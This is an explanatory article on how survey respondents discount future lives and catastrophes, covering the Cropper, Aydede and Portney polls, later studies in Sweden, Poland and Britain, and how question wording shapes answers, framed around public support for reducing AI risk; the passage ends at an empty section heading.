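# How people discount future lives and catastrophes, and what that means for public support for reducing AI risk

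## What it means to discount a future life

Discounting a future benefit or harm means giving it less weight than the same benefit or harm today. Economists developed the idea for money and consumption, but governments also have to decide whether to apply it to human lives. Removing asbestos from buildings costs money now and prevents cancers that would appear 20 to 40 years later. A safer store for nuclear waste may protect people thousands of years from now. To compare such measures with stricter speed limits, which save lives within the year, an official has to decide how much weight to give a death prevented later relative to one prevented now. *Discounting and the Evaluation of Lifesaving Programs* (Cropper and Portney, 1990) describes a heated dispute over this question between the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Office of Management and Budget in the case of asbestos, and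 argues that both were wrong.

The same difficulty arises with any disaster that may be decades away, including a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. Prevention takes money and effort now, and many of the people it would protect do not yet exist. How the public weighs lives at different dates therefore affects how much prevention it will support. Since around 1990, researchers have asked ordinary people to make this comparison directly.

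### From a choice to a yearly rate

In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) surveyed about 3,000 American households by telephone, asking them to choose between saving lives now and saving lives later. Interviewers said that without government action, pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now. The government could afford only one of two equally expensive programmes. Program A would save 100 lives now, and Program B would save 200 lives in 25 years.

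The question deliberately names no real scheme. *Discounting Human Lives* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1991) explains that when pretests mentioned real schemes such as Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, people thought about those schemes and overlooked the numbers and dates. The wording also puts respondents in the position of deciding for society rather than buying safety for themselves.

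Anyone who picks Program A needs more than two later lives to make up for one life today. The interviewers then changed the number of lives Program B would save and asked again, raising it for respondents who had picked Program A and lowering it for those who had picked Program B. There may be a number at which a respondent finds the two equally good. The trade-off ratio is the number of lives saved later that a person values as much as one life saved today. Cropper and colleagues write *a* for the value of a life saved now and *b* for the value of a life saved later, so a person prefers saving X lives now to Y lives later whenever *a*X is greater than *b*Y. The trade-off ratio is then *a* divided by *b*.

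A ratio means little without its date, since two lives for one is a steep discount over ten years and a mild one over a century. The discount rate corrects for this. It is the yearly percentage by which the weight given to a life falls as its date moves further off. If the weight shrinks at a steady rate, a life saved T years from now has the weight exp(−rate × T), and rearranging gives

rate = ln(ratio) / years

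where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose someone regards 2 lives saved in 10 years as equal to 1 life saved today. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, and dividing by 10 gives 0.0693, or about 6.9% a year. (The formula compounds continuously. With interest added once a year, as on a savings account, the same ratio works out at 7.2%.) If the same person demanded 2 lives in 50 years, the rate would be only 1.4%. A ratio of 1 gives a rate of zero, and someone who would give up a life today for less than one life later has a negative rate.

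Over long periods, even a modest discount rate greatly increases the number of future lives that equal one life today. At 6.9% a year, that number doubles every decade, reaching 32 after 50 years and 1,024 after a century.

### Constant and falling rates

That last calculation uses the same yearly rate however distant the date. Economists call this constant discounting, and it has been their standard assumption since Paul Samuelson set out the discounted utility model in 1937. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of research on choices over time, describes the assumption as even-handed, because moving two dated outcomes forward or back by the same amount never changes which one a person prefers. Constant discounting also keeps plans stable, so whatever a person prefers today for the year 2060, they will still prefer when 2060 comes.

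Answers to questions about money do not fit this pattern. When the economist Richard Thaler asked people in 1981 how much they would need later to match $15 now, the median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. Those answers imply average yearly rates of 345%, 120% and 19%, which fall as the wait gets longer.

Suppose a person values one life today as much as 2 lives in 10 years or 4 lives in 50 years. Their average discount rate is 6.9% a year over the 10 years and 2.8% over the 50. The average falls because the value they place on a life halves in the first 10 years but takes another 40 to halve again, a rate of 1.7% a year. This pattern is called present bias. The person gives extra weight to what happens now, so the first years of delay reduce a life's value far more than later years do.

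Cropper and Laibson, in *The Implications of Hyperbolic Discounting for Project Evaluation*, use a simple formula with the same property. In their example, anything that happens after the present is cut once to 60% of its value, then loses a further 1% for each year of delay. They chose these values to fit evidence about delayed rewards in general, not lives, but the example still shows how such a formula differs from a constant rate.

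| Delay | Lives equal to one today, constant 6.9% | Lives equal to one today, present bias | Average yearly rate under present bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.07 | 1.7 | 52% |
| 10 years | 2 | 1.8 | 6.1% |
| 50 years | 32 | 2.8 | 2.0% |
| 100 years | 1,024 | 4.6 | 1.5% |

Someone with present bias discounts a life much more than a constant discounter does for the first year of delay, but very little for the hundredth. Over long horizons, the person with present bias places more value on future lives.

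People who discount this way abandon their own plans. Suppose someone must choose between saving 100 lives in 30 years and saving 150 lives in 31 years. Today both options are in the future, so both are cut to 60% of their value, and the extra year takes off only another 1%. The person clearly prefers to save the 150. Thirty years later, the 100 lives are in the present and count in full, while the 150 lives are still a year away and count as about 89. The same person now chooses the 100. Economists first proposed this formula in 1968 for choices between generations, each of which favours itself, and only later applied it to conflicts within one person. Cropper and Laibson show that under this kind of discounting everyone would be better off if each period's decision makers saved more, but none will do so unless they can bind their successors.

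The arithmetic is more certain than how well it describes real people. Frederick and colleagues compared discount rates across many studies, mostly about money, and found that once they excluded studies with horizons of a year or less, rates no longer fell as the horizon grew. They also cite an experiment in which people discounted a two-year interval at a lower rate than the three eight-month intervals within it, although the rates for those three were about equal. People may discount more when a wait is divided into parts, which would make rates appear to fall with the horizon even if they discount later periods at the same rate as earlier ones. In the studies Frederick and colleagues review, researchers found reversals by asking people to judge both pairs of options on the same occasion, and did not check a month later whether the same people had changed their minds.

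### Reasons for preferring the present

A discount rate measures how much less a person values a later life, but it doesn't explain why. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for the whole effect, whatever its cause, and "time preference" for preferring a benefit sooner rather than later. Applied to lives, pure time preference means giving a life less weight only because of its date, not because it is uncertain, distant or easier to save later. Respondents can have several other reasons for choosing to save 100 lives now over 200 in 25 years.

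Uncertainty is the most obvious reason people may seem to value future lives less than they do. If Program A saves 100 lives today and Program B saves 200 in 25 years, a respondent who thinks Program B has only an even chance of working expects each to save 100 lives, and may see them as equally good. A researcher who overlooked that doubt would compute a discount rate of 2.8% a year, although the respondent cares equally about people today and people in 25 years. Telling respondents to treat the future as certain may not help, because they may be unable to believe it. In an experiment on money that Frederick and colleagues describe, 82% of people preferred 100 Dutch florins immediately to 110 in a month. When both sums had only a 50% chance of being paid, 39% preferred the 100 florins. The immediate payment seems to have appealed to people partly because it was certain.

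Expected progress has a similar effect. A respondent may believe that medicine will by then have found a way to save the 200 people anyway, in which case Program B adds nothing. Cropper and colleagues point out that this respondent may not be answering the intended question, which was how much people value later lives, not how cheaply someone could save them.

Respondents may also discount future lives because of social distance, caring less about strangers, such as the people who will be alive in 2080, than about people they know or resemble. Greene (2024) argues in *Social bias, not time bias* that social distance explains choices between generations better than pure time preference does. In principle, the two motives should lead to different choices. Someone with a pure time preference should discount everyone at a given date equally, whereas someone moved by social distance should discount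 their own great-grandchildren less than other people's and should also give less weight to strangers alive today.

Self-interest can affect respondents' answers even though they are supposed to decide for society. A 70-year-old woman might benefit from a programme that works this year but will probably not live to see one that works in 25 years. Parents may want protection while their children are still young.

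Someone who values one life saved today the same as two saved in 25 years has an annual discount rate of 2.8%, whether the motive is doubt, optimism about medicine or indifference to strangers. Researchers have to ask other questions to tell these motives apart.

Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, clears up the confusion with two distinctions. One is between discounting a future outcome because it brings less benefit and discounting the benefit itself. An example cited by Cropper and Portney shows the difference. Under one set of assumptions, a small cut in a man's risk of dying is worth 70% as much to him at 60 as at 40, because he has fewer years left to gain and so benefits less. If he is 40 now and the protection starts only at 60, as with a cancer that takes twenty years to develop, discounting over the delay at 5% a year lowers the value to 26% of what it would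 be if the protection started now. Only the further drop from 70% to 26% is discounting in the strict sense.

Frederick also distinguishes between one's own future and the futures of other people. Many philosophers see no rational basis for discounting benefit itself, according to the doctoral dissertation *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity* (2000). The best-known defence of such discounting comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit and concerns a single life. He held that the hopes, loves and ideals connecting a person to their later self fade with time, so the self forty years from now is in some ways like another person, and caring less about it cannot be irrational. This argument gives little help with the two programmes, because respondents there compare strangers with strangers and have no connection that could have faded with people who do not yet exist. A high discount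 rate for one's own money or health is therefore weak evidence of how a person values future generations, meaning the people who will be alive after most people now living have died.

### What stated choices can and cannot show

A single answer to the two-programme question only sets a limit on a person's discount rate. Someone who chooses to save 100 lives now over 200 in 25 years has a rate above 2.8% per year, but the answer doesn't show how far above. Follow-up questions narrow the range, and researchers can estimate the ratio for the median person by varying the numbers between respondents. Respondents do pay attention to the task. Cropper and colleagues found that the share who chose the present rose steadily as Program A saved more lives relative to Program B.

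Some people, however, choose to save lives now however many future lives the survey offers instead. They might accept a larger number than the survey offers, or they might refuse to trade present lives for future ones at all. Cropper and colleagues (1991) think it makes no sense to calculate a discount rate for people who refuse. A sample's average rate depends heavily on how researchers treat everyone who always chooses the present.

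Estimates of discounting also depend on the method. Instead of offering choices, researchers can ask people for the number that makes two options equal. This gives an exact ratio, but people often choose round multiples, and the direction of the question can strongly affect the result. In one study of money that Frederick and colleagues report, the median respondent said that $10,000 in thirty years would be as good as $100 today, a rate of about 15% a year. When the question was how much today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median answer was $50, a rate of 2.3%. If people had a settled discount rate, the two answers would imply the same rate. Frederick (2003), in *Measuring intergenerational time preference*, found similar instability for future lives.

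Cropper and colleagues concede that a telephone interview of 12 to 15 minutes is an imperfect way to learn what people think about choices this hard. Respondents in these surveys don't actually pay anything or save anyone, so their answers describe their judgments and do not directly predict how they would vote.

Even a perfect measurement of how people discount future lives would not settle how much weight those lives ought to have. Greene describes a disagreement among those who set discount rates for public policy. Descriptivists think the rate should reflect the preferences people reveal, including their pure time preference. Prescriptivists think it should come from moral analysis, and they often conclude that pure time preference should be zero. A survey that isolates the right motive can therefore give descriptivists evidence about the rate, but prescriptivists would treat the results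 as evidence only of what people believe, which may be mistaken. The moral question is also unsettled. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, examines whether the special concern people may owe to their own kin could justify discounting later generations. He defends the idea against some of Parfit's objections but also points out its limitations.

Economists have another argument for discounting that does not depend on caring less about anybody. Cropper and Portney suppose a planner who values every generation equally. Money not spent on saving lives can be invested, and at 5% a year, $1 million becomes about $11.5 million in fifty years, which later people could use as they saw fit. So the planner should discount the money value of future life-saving at the rate that investment earns. The argument assumes that money can compensate people for a higher risk of death,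 that the funds have other uses, and that investment earns a return. Cropper and Portney add that the institutions needed to pass the compensation on to later generations may not exist. They conclude that a decision maker with a fixed budget that can only go to saving lives can count later lives equally with present ones. The choice between Program A and Program B is of this kind, since both cost the same and the government will fund one or the other, so the return on investment gives a respondent no reason to prefer saving the 100 lives now.

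## How many future lives people trade for one life today

Cropper and colleagues asked people to choose between saving 100 lives now and 200 lives in 25 years. They repeated the question with five different delays and many different numbers of lives, in three telephone polls between November 1990 and November 1991. Economists and psychologists who study how people value future lives still start from their results.

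### Three polls and five delays

The first poll reached about 1,000 households in Maryland. Half compared lives saved now with lives saved in 25 years, and the other half with lives saved in 100 years. The larger or smaller number in the follow-up question varied at random across households.

In the spring of 1991, 564 households in the Washington, D.C. area answered a variant of the question that placed the later lives 50 years away. Interviewers gave each household one of ten numbers of later lives. The follow-up kept the same number but changed the delay to 100 years for respondents who had chosen the later lives and to 25 years for those who had chosen the present.

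That autumn, a national sample of 1,000 households were asked about delays of 5 or 10 years. They also chose between sums of money at different dates, and between saving younger and older people. Other households in the Washington poll answered only the question about age, which brings the total above 3,000. The estimate for each delay is based on 442 to 528 people.

### How a median comes out of yes-or-no answers

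One respondent's two answers give only a range for that person's trade-off ratio. Someone who would save 100 lives now rather than 200 later, but not rather than 1,000 later, has a ratio between 2 and 10. Cropper and colleagues estimated the median person's ratio from the share of respondents who chose to save lives now at each number of later lives.

In the 25-year version, 68% of respondents chose saving 100 lives now over saving 200 later, according to an article on the surveys from Resources for the Future, the research institute where Cropper and Portney were senior fellows. When the later programme would save 500 people, 51% still chose the present, and when it would save 4,000, 38% did. The median ratio, at which respondents split evenly, is therefore just above 5 later lives per life today. Cropper and colleagues put it at 6.

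The shares for larger numbers of future lives come from the follow-up question. The 32% who preferred saving 200 lives later would presumably also prefer saving 500, so only the other 68% needed to be asked about 500. Since 51% of the whole sample chose the present over 500 later lives, about three-quarters of that 68% must have kept their first answer.

| Delay | Median number of later lives equal to one now | Yearly discount rate | Linear curve | Hyperbolic curve |
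|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% | 4 | 4 |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% | 7 | 6 |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% | 7 | 13 |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% | 31 | 23 |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% | 164 | 39 |

The last two columns show how many later lives each of two fitted curves gives. (Cropper and colleagues also quote 45 lives at 100 years, a difference of rounding, and a rate of 3.4%, which is the average of a bell curve fitted to the answers and not the rate of the median person.)

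By these figures, the median American valued a life saved in 50 years at one-eleventh of a life saved now. If people discounted disasters the same way, a million deaths in 50 years would matter to them about as much as 90,000 deaths today.

### Two curves for a falling rate

The annual discount rate falls from 16.8% over 5 years to 3.8% over a century, so a constant rate cannot describe these answers. People discount most steeply in the first five years, a pattern known as present bias. The medians imply a rate of about 6% a year between years 5 and 10, about 5% between years 10 and 25, and 2 to 3% after that.

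Cropper and colleagues tried two formulas for the decline. In the linear one, the rate falls by the same amount every year:

rate in year t = α − βt

Cropper and colleagues fitted two lines for the yearly discount rate because one could not cover both the short and the long delays. The line for 5 and 10 years starts at 34% and reaches zero before year 12. The line for 25 and 100 years starts at 8.7% and reaches zero after about 122 years. If α is the starting rate and β is how much it falls each year, the yearly rates over a delay of T years add up to αT − βT²/2. The exponential of that sum is the number of later lives that equal one today. For 25 years the sum is 0.0866 × 25 − 0.000712 × 25²/2, or 1.94, which gives about 7 lives. Since a straight line eventually gives negative rates, Cropper and colleagues treat it as an approximation over a limited range.

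In the hyperbolic formula, the rate is a constant divided by the number of years:

rate in year t = γ/t

The best estimate of γ is 0.80, so the discount rate is 80% at one year, 8% at ten years and 0.8% at a hundred. The number of future lives that people value as much as one life today is the delay in years raised to the power 0.80, or about 13 for a delay of 25 years.

Cropper and colleagues judge that the linear curve fits better up to 25 years and the hyperbolic curve fits better beyond that. The table supports this, but the linear curve's advantage comes almost entirely from the 25-year delay. At 5 and 10 years, both curves give about twice as many lives as the median respondent wanted, because they follow the average discount rate, which is pulled up by a minority of people with very high rates. At 5 years, the average rate is 27% and the median is 17%.

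The 50-year delay is the best test of the two curves, because neither was fitted to the answers from the Washington poll. At that delay, the hyperbolic curve gives twice as many lives as the median respondent asked for, and the linear curve gives nearly three times as many. The Washington poll had a different sample and a different follow-up question, which may explain part of the gap.

A simpler formula, with the single early cut that Cropper and Laibson later used, comes closer. If a life loses half its weight as soon as it lies in the future, and then 3% of what remains for each year of delay, the number of later lives equal to one now is 2.3 after 5 years, 2.7 after 10, 4.3 after 25, 9.2 after 50 and 42 after 100. The match is weak evidence for this formula because the two values were chosen to fit the five medians, but it shows that several formulas fit the survey results about equally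 well. In their first report, which covered only the 25-, 50- and 100-year delays, Cropper and colleagues had rejected the hyperbolic formula. Their data establish that the discount rate falls with delay, but not the exact form of the decline.

### The spread of answers around the median

People disagreed so much that the median describes few of them. At a delay of 100 years, 47% preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 later. At 25 years, 38% preferred saving 100 now to saving 4,000 later. Even at 5 years, 18% had a discount rate above 72%, meaning they would have saved one person now rather than 36 people five years later.

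About 10% of respondents at each of these delays chose the later programme even when it saved fewer people than the present one, which implies a negative discount rate. Some said they felt responsible for future generations. Cropper and colleagues add that they may have thought the country was already doing too little for those generations, in which case their answers would reflect their views of current policy rather than how they value a life.

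The 100-year median of 44 lives is uncertain because 47% of respondents still chose to save one life now over 70 lives in a century, the highest number interviewers offered. If a little over three percentage points more had done so, the median would have been above 70. With 442 respondents, chance alone can move a share like this by almost five points in either direction. So it is safer to say that about half of respondents would choose one life now over 70 in a century than that the typical person values one life now as much as 44 in a century.

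In the Washington poll, too, the share of respondents who chose to save lives now stayed at about 44% as the number of people saved in 50 years rose from 1,000 to 15,000. This is insensitivity to number, meaning that a judgment barely changes when the number of lives at stake grows many times over. Either these respondents would not trade present lives for any number of later ones, or they stopped attending to the number.

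The answers to the question about age suggest that delay is not the only reason some respondents never chose the future programme. That question offered two medical programmes, one for diseases that kill younger people and one for diseases that kill 60-year-olds, with no delay in either. The median respondent counted one 20-year-old as equal to about seven 60-year-olds, which is close to the effect of a 25-year delay. About 40% would rather save 200 people aged 40 than 6,000 people aged 60, similar to the share who never chose the future programme. Some of those who never chose it may therefore decide which group comes first and then disregard the numbers.

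In the national poll, interviewers asked respondents who kept choosing to save lives today whether any number of later lives would change their minds. About 9% of the people with a 5-year delay and 12% of those with a 10-year delay said that none would. Such refusals raise average discount rates but only partly explain them. When Cropper and colleagues removed the respondents who expected society to save the later lives some other way, the average rate fell from about 8% to 6.5% for a 25-year delay and from about 3% to 2.7% for a 100-year delay.

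### Surveys in other countries

Since then, economists have asked similar questions of people in Sweden, Poland and six less developed countries. In every case, respondents on average gave later lives less weight, and the yearly discount rate changed with the length of the delay. But the size of the discount differed widely.

Johannesson and Johansson (1996), in *The discounting of lives saved in future generations*, surveyed 850 Swedes. Each of three groups chose between saving lives in their own generation and saving lives in future generations, 20, 50 or 100 years later. The estimated discount rates were 25%, 12% and 8% a year. They fall with the delay, as in the United States, but are about twice the American rates at 50 and 100 years. At 8% a year, about 3,000 lives a century from now equal one life now, against 44 in the American polls. Few respondents can have had a firm view that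 3,000 lives would be enough and 2,000 would not, so the figure more likely comes from many of them choosing the present whatever number they heard.

Poulos and Whittington (2000), in *Time preferences for life-saving programs*, surveyed people in six countries in Africa, Eastern Europe and Asia. Their discount rates for lives differed significantly between countries, were much higher than in the United States and Western Europe, and were also not constant over time. The survey asked about lives saved 2 to 10 years later, according to *Explaining environmental health behaviors*, a study of rural India. Because rates are highest over short delays, the fair comparison is with the American rates for 5 and 10 years, 17% and 11%. The results give no direct evidence about how people in poorer countries weigh lives fifty or a hundred years away.

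The closest repetition since 2020 comes from Poland. *Future-Generation Perception* (Foltyn-Zarychta, 2021) analysed an internet survey of 471 people. Respondents imagined a flood-control programme that would save 10 people now, and said how many people a second programme would have to save in 10, 30, 90 and 150 years to be equally good. The average discount rate fell from 13.7% a year at 10 years to 2.6% at 150, close to the American averages of 18% at 10 years and 3.4% at 100.

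Two features of the Polish survey strengthen the case that the rate really falls as the delay grows. First, the same people answered for all four delays. In the American and Swedish surveys, mostly different people answered for different delays, so differences between the groups could have produced the decline. Second, Foltyn-Zarychta told respondents that the "present" programme would take effect after one year, so neither option was immediate. If people only gave extra weight to immediate benefits, their rates should have been about constant, but they were not. A single cut at the start, as in the simple formula above, is therefore unlikely to fully explain the decline.

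The Polish sample was weaker, since only 502 of an estimated 3,500 to 5,000 people contacted returned the questionnaire. Foltyn-Zarychta also removed extreme answers before the analysis, which would lower the average compared with the American data, where very high answers were kept. The length of the delay explained only about 18% of the variation in the discount rates for lives, so most of the variation had other causes.

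Chapman (2001), in *Time preferences for the very long term*, used far longer delays. In the first of three experiments, people discounted at lower rates over delays of 30 to 900 years than over delays of 1 to 30 years. But when the delay was the same, they discounted outcomes for future generations at about the same rate as outcomes for their own. In the third experiment, it made little difference whether a life-saving programme would help people close to the respondent or distant from them. Chapman concluded that the rate depends on the length of the delay and not on who benefits. This is evidence against the idea that people discount later lives mainly because the beneficiaries are strangers, though only for the kinds of closeness that the experiment varied.

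The discount rate falls with longer delays partly because of arithmetic. If a person's ratio hardly changes with the date, the same discount is spread over more years. Someone who always wants twice as many later lives has a rate of 6.9% at 10 years and 0.5% at 150. The limit on how many future lives the surveys offered has a similar effect. In the American polls, a person who chose the present every time had a rate above 72% if the delay was 5 years, but the same choices in the 100-year version implied only a rate above 4.3%. People who think of "later" as a single category may therefore explain some of the decline, but they cannot explain all of it, because the median ratio rose from 2.3 to 44 as the delay grew from 5 years to 100.

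Researchers have also repeatedly found a minority who do not discount future lives at all. In the Polish survey, zero was the most common discount rate for lives at every delay. It was the rate for 34% of respondents at 10 years and about 20% at 30 years or more. Fewer than 4% had negative rates, a smaller share than in the American polls. Foltyn-Zarychta reports that 26 to 28% of participants in Chapman's experiments gave future lives the same weight as present lives.

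Questions about moral concern give a similar share. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, estimate from earlier studies that 20 to 25% of people have high moral concern that does not decline with distance in time. In their own first two surveys of Americans, about 20% and 16% fell into this group. Concern is a weaker test than a trade-off, since people can say they care equally about everybody without giving anything up. The other respondents in the first survey said on average that collective decisions should consider about nine future generations, or roughly 225 years. A few very high answers pull that average up, but many people evidently think distant generations should count while giving each life in them much less weight.

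None of these surveys exactly repeats the original American polls. In the most recent large American study, *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) asked 5,095 people about later lives that were uncertain as well as distant, so the answers reflect discounting for both uncertainty and delay. It is unknown whether Americans today, if asked the original question, would still want six lives saved in 25 years in exchange for one life today.

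### Lives compared with money

If people discount lives as they do money, the results may reflect general impatience and have little to do with how much people value future people. Comparing the two discount rates also mattered legally when Cropper and colleagues did it. In October 1991 a federal appeals court overturned the Environmental Protection Agency's asbestos rules, partly because the agency had discounted the rules' future costs but not the lives they would save.

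In the national poll, respondents imagined winning a lottery and chose between $10,000 now and a larger sum in 5 or 10 years. The typical discount rate for money was about 20% a year over 5 years and 10% over 10 years, compared with 17% and 11% for lives. People with high rates for money also tended to have high rates for lives. Cropper and colleagues found it "comforting" that the public seemed to agree with discounting later lives, and at about the same rate as money.

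Their evidence for equal rates covers delays of only 5 and 10 years, whereas the cancers that asbestos causes appear 20 to 40 years after exposure. The average rates were close, but rates for lives varied about twice as much between people as rates for money. People who answered the money questions first also started from a higher discount rate for lives, at 37% a year compared with 30% for people who answered the questions about lives first. Thinking about a lottery prize may have led some respondents to treat lives more like money.

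Later results conflict. In Chapman's second experiment, people discounted lives, health and financial benefits at similar rates when the benefits went to future generations. In Poland, people discounted money much faster than lives. Over 10 years, the annual rates were 24% for money and 13.7% for lives, and over 150 years they still differed, at 3.4% and 2.6%. Respondents were also less than half as likely to have a zero discount rate for money as for lives.

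The two studies may conflict because the money went to different people. In Chapman's study, both the money and the lives saved were for future generations. The Polish survey asked about a lottery prize of 100 zlotys for the respondent alongside a public programme that saves strangers. Respondents could not use a prize that arrives in 150 years, so a high discount rate for money in that survey may reflect self-interest as much as impatience. For future generations, the relevant comparison is between lives and money for the same later people, and Chapman found no clear difference there.

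## How the wording of the question changes the answer

Nearly all the discount rates cited so far come from people who compared lives saved at one date with lives saved at another. In 2003 the decision researcher Shane Frederick published a survey that tested how far such rates depend on the form of the question. He asked 401 students and registered voters about saving lives now or in the future, using seven question formats. The discount rates differed widely between formats, and in many of them respondents showed no preference for present generations over future ones. Frederick concluded that each format draws attention to some considerations, such as doubt about whether a later programme will work, and away from others.

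### Choosing, matching and rating

The American polls of the early 1990s offered a choice between two programmes. Frederick found lower discount rates with matching, in which respondents fill in the number that makes the two programmes equally good. He suspected that a choice question gives a hint that matching does not. People asked to choose between 100 lives now and 200 later may infer that later lives are supposed to count for less, since otherwise the answer would be too obvious to be worth asking for.

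The amounts offered can also influence people's answers. In surveys about money, people who first choose between $100 now and $103 next year are then more willing to wait for $120 than people who first choose between $100 now and $140 next year, because they judge the second offer against the first.

*How to measure time preferences*, by Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues, compared two ways of asking about delays of up to 50 years. In the choice format, people picked between given sums. In matching, they stated the sum that would make two options equally attractive. In one scenario, a city could pay each citizen $300 now or invest the money and pay a different sum later. The size and order of the sums on offer influenced people's discount rates in the choice format. But people understood choices more easily than matching, and their choices better predicted real behaviour, such as whether they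 smoked. The experiments covered money and air quality. For lives saved a century from now, researchers have no comparable behaviour against which to check the answers.

The direction of the question affects answers about lives, as it does answers about money. The two economists who estimated Swedish discount rates for lives later tested this in telephone interviews with about 1,700 people. One group compared 100 lives saved today with some number of future lives, and the other compared 100 future lives with some number saved today. The change had a major effect on how many future lives people treated as equal to one life today.

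In a third format, rating, respondents judge how good a single programme is. Researchers can show different dates to different people, so that nobody sees two dates side by side. In an experiment published in 1988, the economist George Loewenstein asked one group of students what they would pay for a $100 restaurant voucher valid immediately, and another group what they would pay for one valid from six months later. The two groups offered about the same amount. When he asked people about changing the date, those with the later voucher would pay $10 to use it six months sooner, and those with the immediate one wanted $23 to wait six months. The date seems to have mattered mainly when the question drew attention to it.

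Someone who hears only that a programme will save 200 people in 25 years may give the date little thought. A low discount rate from ratings can therefore mean either that people value later lives as much as present ones or that they did not notice the delay. Choice questions can draw too much attention to the delay, because it is one of only two differences between the programmes.

### Three generations instead of two dates

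In the version of Frederick's survey that differs most from the American polls, respondents chose between two programmes that each save 300 lives. One saves all 300 in "your generation", and the other saves 100 each in your generation, your children's and your grandchildren's. About 80% chose the equal split.

The median answers from the American polls would predict the reverse. If generations are 25 years apart, those answers imply that one life now is worth six lives in the next generation or 11 in the one after. The equal split is then worth about 126 present lives (100 + 17 + 9), and the other programme is worth 300. Someone who simply added up lives at these ratios would never choose the equal split.

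In *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?*, Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017) asked nearly 10,000 British adults a more elaborate version of the question. Interviewers asked it face to face between 2013 and 2015, as part of an Office for National Statistics survey of a random sample of households. Respondents were told that the government was considering three health policies but could afford only one. Each would start next year, stay in place for 30 years and cost the same.

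Graham and colleagues asked respondents to choose among three policies. Policy A would save 3 million lives in the respondent's own generation, 2 million in their children's and 1 million in their grandchildren's. Policy B would save nobody in their own generation and 3 million in each of the other two. Policy C would save 2 million in each. More than half of respondents chose C, and Graham and colleagues worried that people were picking it because it looked fair, without weighing the generations against each other. In later months they changed Policy C to save 1 million lives in the respondent's own generation, 2 million in their children's and 3 million in their grandchildren's.

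They also worried that saving children and grandchildren was an emotional subject, so a second pair of questions asked instead about disastrous floods that would damage homes, businesses and transport. The pattern was the same, with hundreds of floods prevented in place of millions of lives saved.

| Choice | Lives, C equal | Lives, C rising | Floods, C equal | Floods, C rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
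| A: most for own generation | 13% | 23% | 29% | 32% |
| B: nothing for own generation | 26% | 22% | 26% | 21% |
| C: equal or rising | 54% | 51% | 40% | 40% |
| No preference | 8% | 5% | 6% | 8% |

All three policies save six million lives in total, so anyone who weights all generations equally has no reason to prefer one policy to another. Anyone who gives each later generation even slightly less weight than the one before should choose Policy A, and anyone who gives each later generation more weight should choose Policy B. Policy C is never the best choice under a steady discount, positive or negative, yet it was the most popular in all four versions. Many respondents must have cared about how the benefits were spread, or had some other reason to avoid A and B.

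Graham and colleagues contrast these choices with the standard economic method. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, Policy B is worth 36% as much as Policy A, and the equal split is worth 77% as much. An official who used that rate would recommend Policy A, which the fewest people chose when the question was about lives and the equal split was available.

People who chose Policy A were older on average than those who chose C (50 versus 44 in the first question about lives). Age was the only characteristic that predicted a preference for Policy A in all four versions after Graham and colleagues controlled for the others. In the questions about lives, people who had never been responsible for a child also had higher odds of choosing A than people who had raised children in the past, 1.4 times as high in one version and 1.5 times in the other. In the version with an equal split, the odds were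 also higher for people in poor health and for those without educational qualifications.

These differences are small compared with the overall pattern. No group had a majority for Policy A, and in both questions about lives, at least 73% of people who had never been parents did not choose it. When the question was about floods, however, A was the most popular choice in two groups. Parents whose children were over 16 chose it slightly more often than C, and people without qualifications chose it by a wide margin (38% to 25% in the first version).

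### A preference for even spreads

Students in California similarly preferred an even distribution over a period of only three years, too short for different generations to matter. In *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time*, Guyse, Keller and Huynh (2020) asked 101 undergraduates to rate three ways of saving 24 lives on a scale from 1 to 10: all this year, all in the third year, or eight in each year. The students did the same for lives lost, for 600 lives, and for sequences starting 15 years from now, which made eight scenarios in all.

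In every scenario, 55% to 62% of students gave the top rating to the even spread. Someone who discounts later lives should give it to saving everybody this year, or to having all the deaths in the third year. Only two of the 101 students fitted this pattern in all eight scenarios, and 67 never did. Three always gave the top rating to the sequence that improved over time, which implies a negative discount rate. No student rated all the options equally in every scenario, as someone who cares only about the total would.

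To describe these ratings, Guyse and colleagues used a formula from Loewenstein and the economist Drazen Prelec. It adds two terms to the total number of lives, one for whether the lives come early or late and one for how unevenly they fall. Both terms depend on how far the running total of lives saved lags behind an even spread. If all 24 lives are saved in the third year, the running total is 8 behind after one year, 16 behind after two and level at the end, so the gaps add up to 24. If all are saved in the first year, the running total is ahead by 16 and then by 8, and the gaps add up to −24. If each life counts as one unit, the three options are worth

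all in the third year: 24 + 24β + 24σ

eight a year: 24

all in the first year: 24 − 24β + 24σ

where β is positive for people who like improvement and σ is negative for people who dislike unevenness. The even spread comes out best when σ is negative and larger in size than β. When Guyse and colleagues fitted the formula to each student's ratings, this was true of 68 of the 101. The formula describes people only roughly, since the average correlation between its predictions and a student's actual ratings was 0.6.

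The students' instructions may have encouraged this result. The scale ran from a "relatively poor" to a "relatively excellent distribution of lives", so students were asked to judge distribution. Every option saved or lost the same number of people, so they could also favor an even sequence without letting more people die. Average ratings were about the same for saving 600 lives as for saving 24. This insensitivity to number suggests that many students were judging the shape of the sequence and paying little attention to the number of lives.

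Whether people prefer sequences that improve over time depends on the task. Earlier studies, many of them about money, had found this preference. Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, did not find it when they instead asked people to allocate benefits over time or to put a price on a sequence. They propose that people have motives for favouring the present, favouring the future and treating all dates alike, and that the task affects which motive has most influence. In one of their experiments, answers to the different tasks no longer conflicted when the same people did all of them, which is why Guyse and colleagues gave every student all eight scenarios. People may adjust their answers once they can see how the questions relate.

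### Whether the heavy discount is an artefact

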